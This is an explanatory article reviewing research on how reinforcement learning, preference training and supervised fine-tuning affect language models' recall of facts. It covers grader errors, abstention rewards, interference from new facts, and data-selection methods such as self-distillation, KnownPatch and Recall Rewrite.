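RL samples new answers throughout training and makes the wrong ones less likely. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. In a group of five rollouts, one gives the correct answer, "Ribe", and the other four give other towns. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and each wrong answer has −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5. If four answers are correct, each has an advantage of 0.5, and the wrong answer has −2.

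If all five answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model could give the same confident false answer throughout training without penalty. This reward therefore discourages false answers only on questions the model sometimes gets right.

Yang and colleagues credit the combination of fresh samples and penalties for RL's advantage. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Rejection fine-tuning gives every question with a right answer the same weight, whereas GRPO gives more weight to right answers that are rare. Running GRPO without the penalties would be a cleaner test.

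Among methods that need no training, majority voting barely helped, and prompting the models to reason step by step helped inconsistently and always less than RL.

### Which wrong answers became right

RL was much more likely to fix a wrong answer when the model already gave the right one some of the time. Yang and colleagues took questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the models got wrong under greedy decoding before RL, and counted the right answers in 128 random samples for each question. They then checked whether the greedy answer was right after RL. Training fixed 6–13% of the questions with no right samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and about 84% of those with 65 or more.

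Training would have about an even chance of correcting the model's answer to the Lorn question, which was right in 12 samples. That would be surprising if RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, because sharpening would favour "Aarhus", which the model gives five times as often as "Ribe". Training on other questions would have to change how the model chooses between the two towns. The hidden-state experiments suggest how this could happen, since models often contain information about which answer is right that their output doesn't reflect.

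The pass@k results also suggest that RL mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. One or two samples from a trained model were about as likely to include a right answer as 16 or 32 from the untrained one. With 256 samples from each, the two were almost equally likely to include one.

### A right answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts

Yang and colleagues also compared training questions of different difficulty, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They trained separate models on equal numbers of questions that the original model had answered correctly in none of 128 samples, in 3 to 64, or in 65 or more. They then measured how much of the full training set's improvement each group recovered:

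recovery = (accuracy after subset − original accuracy) / (accuracy after full set − original accuracy)

Training on only the questions with no correct sampled answers recovered 83% of the gain, though they made up only about 18% of the training data. The middle group recovered 70% and the easiest group 31%. The two harder groups combined recovered the full gain.

The three figures add up to 184%, so the 83% can't be a share of a total. Training on any of the groups improves accuracy in overlapping ways, and training on the hardest group does so most efficiently.

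RL can learn from such questions because the model may still occasionally produce the right answer, even if none of 128 samples contains it. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of 128 samples contains it is 0.999¹²⁸, or 88%. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts includes it is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%.

Yang and colleagues used groups of five, so the chance per group was lower, but they visited each question eight times. The last column of the table assumes that probabilities stay constant during training and that there are 1,800 questions (18% of 10,000), which makes 14,400 groups over eight visits.

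| Chance of a right answer | Missed by 128 samples | Appears in a group of 16 | Appears in a group of 5 | Expected groups of 5 with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 14.9% | 4.9% | about 706 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 1.6% | 0.5% | about 72 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.16% | 0.05% | about 7 |

So even if the model answered correctly only 1 time in 1,000, it would produce dozens of right answers to learn from. Each has an advantage of 2, and rewarding it makes it more likely to appear the next time the question comes up. The team saw average rewards on these questions start near zero and rise steadily.

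Whether dozens are enough depends on the setting. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied tiny models that play text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model must switch to another. RL taught the model to switch in one run in ten when they expected 10 groups to include a successful switch, in about half of runs when they expected about 35, and in nine runs in ten when they expected 80. When successes were too rare, RL reduced the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

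These thresholds vary with the model and training recipe, so they don't show how many right answers factual training needs. But they suggest that RL could make a fact harder to recall if the model never produces the right answer during training. They also show that a few successes can teach a general habit. Models that learned to switch to the new tool usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test, including one for which they had never tried it during RL.

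### Better recall, better guessing or easier grading

Higher accuracy on new facts doesn't prove better recall. The trained model might phrase its answers in a way the grader accepts more often, or it might have learned which answers are common in the dataset.

Yang and colleagues checked their grading model against human graders and found that it overstated the gain from RL. People graded 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after, taken from Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, while the grading model accepted 45 and 59. The grading model never accepted an answer that people rejected, so the trained models weren't being rewarded for false answers. But it wrongly rejected 11 right answers from before training and only 5 from after, so it measured a gain of 14 points where people measured 8.

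If these rejection rates held across the full test sets, the average gain across the two models and two datasets would fall from 11.5 points to about 6. This estimate is very rough, because samples of 100 leave the human-graded gain uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

Grading errors may also account for some of the 6–13% repair rate, and could be one reason why training on seemingly inaccessible questions was surprisingly effective. People accepted a fifth (11 of 55) of the untrained model's answers that the grading model had marked wrong. If the grader rejects a correct answer because it is too brief or uses another form of a name, it may do so in all 128 samples. The question then looks inaccessible, and RL can appear to repair it by changing only the answer's wording.

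Formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because supervised fine-tuning also shows the model how gold answers are formatted but added only 1.4 points on Natural Questions.

Better guessing seems more important on PopQA, where supervised fine-tuning achieved about 80% of RL's gain. PopQA builds its questions from a few templates, such as "What genre is…?", so training can teach a model which genres are common answers. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) used ordinary training examples to search for prompts that bring out stored facts, and found prompts that produced correct answers even from a randomly initialised model, which hadn't been trained on any text.

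Training and test questions can also share answers. Yang and colleagues' filter treats "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" as different facts, so one can appear in training and the other in the test. Reinforcing the answer "J.K. Rowling" to one question may well help the model answer the other. In Yue and Vance's PopQA data, 324 of 750 new questions either had the same gold label as a training question or were worded very similarly to one.

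Yang and colleagues had no control that would measure guessing directly, such as questions about events after the models' training. But answers to Natural Questions are varied, so guessing alone probably couldn't add 14 points there. Some improvement in recall most likely explains the rest of the gain, but that improvement could be considerably smaller than the reported gains.

Research on mathematics and physics suggests similar caution. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that short RL runs in mathematics mainly teach formatting, while 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when format didn't affect the grade. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that reward made models more reliable on the problems they practised, but that gains on new problems came mainly from finishing answers within the length limit. Answers of a few words rarely exceed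 that limit.

### How many right answers become wrong

The change in accuracy after training is the number of answers that training corrects minus the number it spoils. Out of 100 Natural Questions, Llama originally got about 30 right, and training added a net 16. It could have corrected 16 and spoiled none, or corrected 19 and spoiled 3. Yang and colleagues report only the net change and the rates at which training corrected answers that were originally wrong.

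Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When an answer key supplied the rewards, about 1.5 answers per 100 new questions went from wrong to right and 1.3 went from right to wrong. When they prevented the trained models from saying "I don't know", accuracy was within half a point of the original models' accuracy, leaving out runs that abstained on nearly everything. The models had learned when to answer but had barely improved at recalling new facts.

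The two experiments used the same base models and overlapping datasets, but quite different training.

| | Yang and colleagues | Yue and Vance |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 2,000–10,000 | 750 |
| Answers sampled during a run | up to 400,000 | 30,720 |
| Weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grading of test answers | 72B model with the gold label | answer key, then Claude Sonnet 5.5 for rejected answers |

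The drift penalty is a likely reason for the difference. Without it, 22–94% of the answers Yue and Vance's models gave to new questions changed, but accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient grading model. Less practice may also have limited the gains. But Yue and Vance also checked answers marked wrong against the answer key, which should have removed much of any improvement due to wording alone. Applying the same check to Yang and colleagues' models would show how much of their gain remains.

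Ying and colleagues also found little transfer when they used Yang and colleagues' method as a baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and included some related facts in each prompt. Accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions, from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA, and from 18.0% to 18.3% on PopQA. This suggests that rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't always improve its recall, though it isn't a failed replication, because the training was a single pass over a different kind of question.

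### When the grader rejects right answers

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding only exact matches with the gold label. This should teach the expected wording at least as well as rewards from a grading model, but accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only 1.4 to 3.7 points. They attribute the small gain to sparse rewards. Exact matching also penalises right answers that use different words. Even Yue and Vance's more lenient answer key rejected 37–39% of the right answers on Natural Questions. Four of their six Qwen runs on that dataset ended with a model that answered "I don't know" to every question.

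The effects of mistaken penalties can spread to new questions even when knowledge doesn't. Llama's training set included 12 questions about the capitals of former states that it answered correctly. Yue and Vance changed only the grader's verdicts on those 12. When the grader accepted all 12 answers, the trained model refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals that it had known but not practised. When the grader rejected them all, the model refused to name 90%. In related runs, when the researchers blocked "I don't know", Llama could still name about 95% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had made well-known facts unavailable without erasing them.

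### What accuracy leaves out

Yang and colleagues did not measure abstention or confidence, so their results can't show directly how much hallucination fell. If Llama never abstained, its rate of false answers on Natural Questions fell from about 70% to 54%. But if the original model declined 20% of the questions and the trained model answered all of them, the rate rose from about 50% to 54%, even though accuracy improved by 16 points. The prompt asked for a short answer, so abstentions were probably rare. The reward still encourages guessing, as ordinary benchmark scoring does.

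A reward that favours abstention too strongly can instead teach a model to withhold what it knows. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the KnowRL method gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, which is more than refusing earns only when p is above two thirds. The model would therefore learn to refuse on nearly every weakly held fact. The same paper reproduced the reported gain of one factuality method, but found that refusals had risen from 10% to 93% and the model gave fewer right answers in total.

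### Rewarding answers after reasoning

Melody Ma and John Hewitt tested whether rewards can also improve recall when a model reasons before it answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. The model earned 1 point for an exact match with the gold label and half a point for a longer answer containing it. It received a small penalty for omitting the required answer tags.

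They scored the results with two metrics, each a percentage of questions. Exact match requires the gold wording, while extracted recall uses another model to pick out the answer and then checks whether that answer contains the gold label.

| Dataset | Exact match before → after | Extracted recall before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
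| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, about 17 of the 27 points gained on exact match disappear under the more forgiving measure, but the remaining 10 are still a useful improvement. Gains were smaller on the other datasets, and the change in extracted recall on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning from questions it had answered correctly. This raised extracted recall on TriviaQA to only 63.8%, so RL did more than train the model to imitate its past successes. Fine-tuning on gold labels with almost no reasoning did much worse, and the model answered only about 26% of questions correctly.

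It is less clear whether the model learned to reason better. Its reasoning grew only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and often reached the right answer earlier. For a question about Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model generated the answer that there had never been one, whereas the trained model produced Kim Campbell's name almost immediately. Ma and Hewitt say that the trained model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately". Their reward depends only on the answer and its format, so training can reinforce false statements in the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

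Ying and colleagues reward the recall of related facts more directly. Their method, VAKE, first trains a model to write facts that link the question to its answer. A frozen copy of the original model then uses these facts to answer, and the trained model receives a reward if that answer is right. After this stage, RL trains the model to reason and answer by itself. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 59.5% on TriviaQA and from 17.8% to 21.2% on PopQA, although it had trained only on HotpotQA. Ordinary RL with reasoning reached 52.5% and 18.9%. In these tests, the models also received a few retrieved facts, after any that contained the answer had been removed. The results fit the factual-priming experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, in which recalling related facts made an answer easier to recall.

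### Lowering the probability of popular falsehoods

Preference training might work better if both answers in a pair come from the model. In *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced PKUE, which applies preference optimisation to a model's own responses to simple factual questions. They also built a Chinese dataset of 181,000 questions in 21 subject areas, and they grade answers as right, wrong or refused.

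PKUE improved results on several kinds of factual task, on general tasks and in another language. Memorised answers or wording do not easily explain the transfer across languages, though the gains on general tasks suggest that the training did more than improve recall. Yang and colleagues gained little from DPO, but they used gold labels as the preferred answers, and the model might rarely have produced those answers itself.

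Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, focus on the false answers that compete with a weakly held fact. They argue that a model that reads about some facts far more often than others learns to give popular answers regardless of the subject. It might answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of Arno, for which their gold label is "Florence". They collect the wrong answers that a model most often ranks highly for each type of question, then use DPO to make them less likely relative to the right answer. Although they call the method "debiasing then learning", they simultaneously train the model to predict the question and its right answer as ordinary text.

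Lowering a falsehood doesn't necessarily raise the truth. For each pair, DPO tries to increase

(new P(right) / old P(right)) ÷ (new P(wrong) / old P(wrong))

Suppose training lowers the probability of the wrong answer, "Aarhus", from 47% to 5%, and that of the right answer, "Ribe", from 9.4% to 5%. The ratio of these changes, Ribe's to Aarhus's, is 0.53 / 0.11, or about 5. Under DPO this is a clear improvement, since any ratio above 1 is progress. But the model now gives the right answer about half as often, and 90% of the time it names a town other than these two.

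Something like this seems to have happened when Liu and colleagues used DPO alone. The table shows accuracy on PopQA.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Right answers as text only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

For Qwen3-4B, DPO alone also reduced the share of questions for which the model's top 50 candidate answers included a correct one, from 31.6% to 18.1%. But on a second set of questions, it raised accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%. The combination was the most accurate for all three models on both sets, so penalizing popular falsehoods seems to help when the model also learns the correct answers.

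These gains are not comparable with Yang and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, repeated three times, and describe no separate set of facts for testing, so the models may simply have learned the answers. The training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%.

Because this method supplies the answer, it can reach facts that RL can't. When Liu and colleagues asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's candidates. Its probability was about 6 in 10³³, so no realistic number of rollouts would have produced it.

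## Which facts should supervised fine-tuning use?

Supervised fine-tuning can use any fact, even one the model would never produce by itself. But teaching a model new facts tends to make it worse at recalling facts it already knows. Training only on facts it knows perfectly avoids this but may make weakly held facts harder to recall. In the best-known experiment, the most useful examples were facts the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others.

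This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that the hardest questions produced most of the gain in RL, largely because RL does not reinforce any fact that the model never produces.

### Unknown facts and partly known facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on fixed-size question sets and varied the share of Unknown facts, which the model had never got right. They tested it on other facts, so it had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

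The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. By then it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown facts beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and the Unknown facts had made it clearly worse on the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

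test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and Unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the set is Unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points of accuracy and learning the Unknown half removes about 4.2. Accuracy also fell on question types absent from training, though the effect was only about a third as large. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company.

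The team then trained a separate model on each SliCK category and one on the natural mix of all four. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The last three columns give accuracy on each category of known test fact after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test facts, best stopping point | All test facts, 50 passes | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 8.5 |
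| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 17.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, mainly because it improved recall of other MaybeKnown facts while barely reducing recall of HighlyKnown ones. Long training on WeaklyKnown facts gave the highest accuracy on other WeaklyKnown facts, 4 points above training on MaybeKnown facts, but its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was 24 points lower.

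With early stopping, the natural mix did as well as MaybeKnown facts alone. A trainer who can stop at the right time may therefore not need to sort the facts, which would save a lot of computation. Choosing when to stop is harder when the training data covers many tasks whose accuracy peaks at different times.

Replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know" also helped. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% with the original labels. With these labels, long training did little further damage. The model still lost about one right answer for every five errors it avoided, a better rate than ConfQA achieved with a larger model that already abstained on some questions.

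### How a model learns to ignore the name

Like unknown facts, facts that a model has stored poorly may make bad training examples. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) tested this in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They trained small models on invented facts, some of which appeared far more often than others, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about either the most common or the least common facts. Training on common facts gave about 10% higher accuracy on other questions, even when the models could reproduce every fact in its original form. The gap shrank with more pretraining, which suggests that weak storage caused it.

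The proposed explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word of a question influences the answer. To answer "In which town was the botanist Edda Lorn born?", a model can use the name to retrieve a stored fact, or use the other words to produce a town that is often a right answer to such questions. When the link between name and answer is strong, training increases attention to the name. When the link is weak, the other words predict the training answer better, so attention shifts to them. Those words are the same in every question of that type, so the model then pays less attention to the name in all of them.

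Suppose an answer's score is the strength of its link multiplied by the attention on the words that support it. The generic answer, "Aarhus", has a strength of 1, and the weakly stored fact, "Ribe", has a strength of 1.5. If attention is split evenly between the name and the rest of the question, "Ribe" scores 0.75 and "Aarhus" scores 0.5. If training cuts attention to the name to 30%, "Ribe" drops to 0.45 and "Aarhus" rises to 0.7, although the stored link hasn't changed. A fact with a strength of 4 would still score higher than "Aarhus", at 1.2. These numbers are invented, but Ghosal and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer. So training that reduces attention to the name does the most damage to weakly stored facts.

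They also tested real models. They took PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them by the subject's popularity into two training sets with the same answers and types of question. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects got 44.5% right and the model trained on obscure ones got 37.4%. The first model also attended more to the subjects' names, and its advantage was greatest on less popular test subjects.

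Ghosal and colleagues found that, on three ordinary question sets, training on the better-known half of the facts beat training on the lesser-known half by 4 to 7 points, and matched or beat training on all the facts. A random half did only slightly worse than the better-known half, so including some well-known facts seems to prevent most of the damage from training on lesser-known ones.

"Harm" in these comparisons means doing worse than a model trained on better-known facts. Even fine-tuning on obscure subjects made the model much more accurate than it was without fine-tuning, when it got only 20.1% of the PopQA test questions right. Popularity is also only a proxy for how well a model has stored a fact. The obscure half probably contained facts that the real models had never stored, and only the experiments with invented facts distinguish poorly stored facts from missing ones.

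The preference for well-known facts is compatible with the finding that MaybeKnown facts work best. HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts together made up 47% of the facts tested on PaLM 2-S, so the better-known half of a similar dataset would contain both.

### What a model learns from questions it can't answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, hypothesize that a model that can't link an unfamiliar training question to its answer can still reduce its training error by learning which answers usually go with such questions. After fine-tuning, it would then give those answers to other unfamiliar questions.

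They tested this by changing only the labels of unfamiliar training questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they made the correct answer B or C in every unfamiliar example and spread it evenly across all four letters in familiar ones. As the test questions became less familiar, the trained Llama 2 7B moved towards choosing B and C half the time each. On TriviaQA, they labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions instead, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

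This suggests that unfamiliar questions are useful in training if the target response is to admit not knowing the answer. Removing these questions prevents the model from learning to guess, but also removes examples that could teach it when to abstain.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in RL. They gave models 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, and either −3 or 0 for abstaining. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models learned to guess when abstaining earned −3 and to abstain when it earned 0. Penalties for wrong answers therefore don't prevent guessing unless abstaining scores better than guessing does on average.

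### When new facts interfere with old ones

These studies suggest that training a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it either to ignore names or to guess. Kaplan and colleagues argued in April 2026 that the main cause of hallucination is instead a form of forgetting, in which new facts interfere with old ones about subjects that the model represents similarly.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question format and its test accuracy peaked at 93%. As it went on to learn the Unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout. Each model is compared with its own peak, so the drop shows a loss of recall and not just a smaller benefit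 from training.

Self-distillation cut the loss to about 2 points. The team trained the model on the known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then continued training on all the facts, with an extra penalty when the model's output probabilities moved away from the teacher's:

total loss = error on the training answers + λ × distance from the teacher's probabilities

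The weight λ was 1. The model still has to learn that a new place is in Greece, but the penalty discourages changes to its output that the new fact doesn't require. The table compares the final accuracy, in percent, of this and other methods.

| Method | Other known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Penalty for moving the parameters | 80.9 | 94.9 |
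| LoRA (trains a small set of added parameters) | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Updating only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Training on known facts only | 95.8 | not included |

Updating only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it suits developers who want to teach only a format or style. It was less reliable in the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where the same protection required training only a single component of the attention layers.

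To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million name-like places and by at most 4 points after a million random identifiers. If the model were running out of storage, both kinds should have done similar damage.

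They also replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The more closely the original model's internal representation of a name resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names, and 10.3 for the unaltered invented names.

Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory in which each subject's internal representation retrieves an answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece strengthens "Greece" for every subject with a similar representation:

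change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = strength of the update × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

One such change has little effect, but many together can push "Greece" past "Italy". The chance of forgetting rises with the total overlap and falls with the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. On this account, weakly held facts should be the most vulnerable because their lead is small.

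The experiment with random identifiers is strong evidence against a capacity limit but weaker evidence against a guessing habit. A model could learn to guess only when a question contains an identifier like "Loc_fcfb46ee", which would not affect its answers about Milan. Self-distillation would also suppress a change in answering habits, since it limits changes to the output probabilities. Interference and a guessing habit that spreads between similar questions are hard to tell apart by their effects on accuracy.

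The losses may also be smaller in practice. The team fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset in which few examples are plain statements of fact. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. Self-distillation raised it by 3.1 points, and responses were at least as good.

### What happens to weakly held facts

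Kaplan and colleagues also tested the categories in between. The table gives approximate accuracy in percent on facts that weren't in the training set.

| Test facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 80 | 92 | 95 |
| MaybeKnown | 43 | 58 | 60 |
| WeaklyKnown | 14 | 13 | 4–5 |

The new facts reduced accuracy most on MaybeKnown facts, as the memory account predicts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on them by 21 points, from 64%, compared with 13 points for HighlyKnown facts. The two larger models lost 18–19 points on MaybeKnown facts and 11–12 on HighlyKnown ones. Experiments that test only well-known facts therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy.

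For WeaklyKnown facts, however, training only on HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy from about 15–17% to 4–5%. Adding Unknown facts to the training set largely prevented this drop. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts reinforces a way of retrieving answers that works poorly for weakly stored facts. If so, the safest training set for well-known facts could make the weakest ones harder to retrieve.

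This evidence is only suggestive so far. WeaklyKnown facts made up 5.3% of a development set of 3,530, so the fall amounts to about 20 facts. The answers were countries, capitals and languages, which a model can sometimes guess, and training on Unknown facts may have preserved lucky guesses more than memory. But PaLM 2-S showed a similar pattern, getting about 9% of WeaklyKnown facts right after training only on HighlyKnown facts, compared with 14% after training on the natural mix.

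### Putting known facts last

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested whether the order of training matters. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of them and tested it on the rest.

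When all the birth-year questions in fine-tuning were about people the model had never read about, it correctly answered 25.2% of birth-year questions about people it had read about, compared with 54.9% when the fine-tuning questions used known people. This gap appeared after only three passes through the fine-tuning data, so stopping early may not help if every example of some type is unknown. The harm was much milder when even a minority of the examples of that type were known. Whether a type of fact was entirely new mattered more than the overall share of new facts. The same pattern appeared with real facts from EntityQuestions.

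Attention to the person's name fell as accuracy fell, as Ghosal and colleagues had predicted. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, the model made far fewer errors on the affected type. This result is better evidence than the correlation alone. However, the penalty also limited useful changes to attention and slightly lowered accuracy in a model trained only on known facts.

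Their remedy, KnownPatch, places a small number of known facts at the end of training. In the hardest test, the first 80% of the data was unknown facts and the final 20% was known facts, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Mixing the same examples at random worked less well, so order matters. Using known facts for only the final 5% also helped. So did using known facts of other types, which suggests that the patch does more than reinforce particular facts. These gains are in recall of old facts. Self-distillation preserved both old and new facts, so someone who wants the model to keep both would need a comparison of the two methods.

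The harm spread mainly between questions with similar wording. After the model learned unknown facts through one reasoning task, its accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks that used similar words but asked something different, and by only 6.7% on tasks that asked the same thing in different words. Together with the effect of name-like places, this suggests that changes spread to whatever the model treats as similar, even when the facts are unrelated.

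### Removing claims the model can't recall

Most fine-tuning data consists of long answers that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims, so dropping whole examples would waste much of it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) edited the answers instead. They trained Qwen3-4B using 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers.

The Recall Rewrite method splits each answer into separate claims. For every claim that depends on knowledge, a stronger model writes five questions, and the model being trained answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the claims that fail this test, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims pass.

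This rule removes most weakly held facts. Suppose the model gets a claim right in 70% of samples and contradicts it in the rest. Each question then has a 51% chance of producing at least one contradiction, and the rule has only about a 48% chance of keeping the claim. It would almost never keep the Lorn fact.

Becker and colleagues asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages. UNIT-cut is an existing method that removes claims the model considers improbable.

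| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also half the supported ones, mostly because the model refused to write about half the people. The paper's main score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but a refusal counts as fully accurate. For the people the model wrote about, the average score was about 52.

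The paper describes a trade-off between making fewer errors and giving more information, but the loss of information seems to become large only with the stricter filter. UNIT-cut avoided about a third of the unsupported claims while losing almost no supported ones. On a second test, with 500 varied subjects, UNIT-cut again reduced errors without losing supported claims, while Recall Rewrite reduced errors further but lost about a quarter of the supported claims.

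Refusals can also be wrong. On a set of questions, half of which mentioned things that don't exist, Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate from 51% to 79% for the unanswerable questions and from about 24% to 47% for the answerable ones (the second pair is calculated from the published precision). A model trained this way makes fewer false statements about weakly held facts partly because it declines to state those facts.

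Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals (302) the same. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Mixing in some known claims didn't help here, unlike in the experiments with short answers. The model's refusals also fell from 214 to 13 when half the training claims were unknown. The model seems to learn when to refuse only if its other training answers contain only claims it knows.

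Another method replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. This did not reduce errors, so avoiding unfamiliar claims isn't enough if the training answers contain the model's mistakes.

### Why hard facts help in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, facts the model never gets right are the worst choice. But in Yang and colleagues' RL experiments, training on questions the model never answered correctly in 128 samples recovered 83% of the full gain, more than any easier group. Neither method does best with facts the model already knows well. Their results on facts with no observed right answer may differ because of who produces the answer, whether training penalises wrong answers, or what counts as hard.

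Who produces the answer matters because it determines which facts affect the model at all. In supervised fine-tuning, if the answer is a single token with probability p, the push towards it is proportional to 1 − p. The push is therefore strongest for facts that the model has never stored. In RL, a question has an effect only if some rollouts are right and others wrong. With groups of five, the chance of this is

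1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

| Chance of a right answer | Push in supervised fine-tuning | Groups of five that change the model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 41% |
| 9.4% (the Lorn question) | 0.91 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | almost 1 | 0.0005% |

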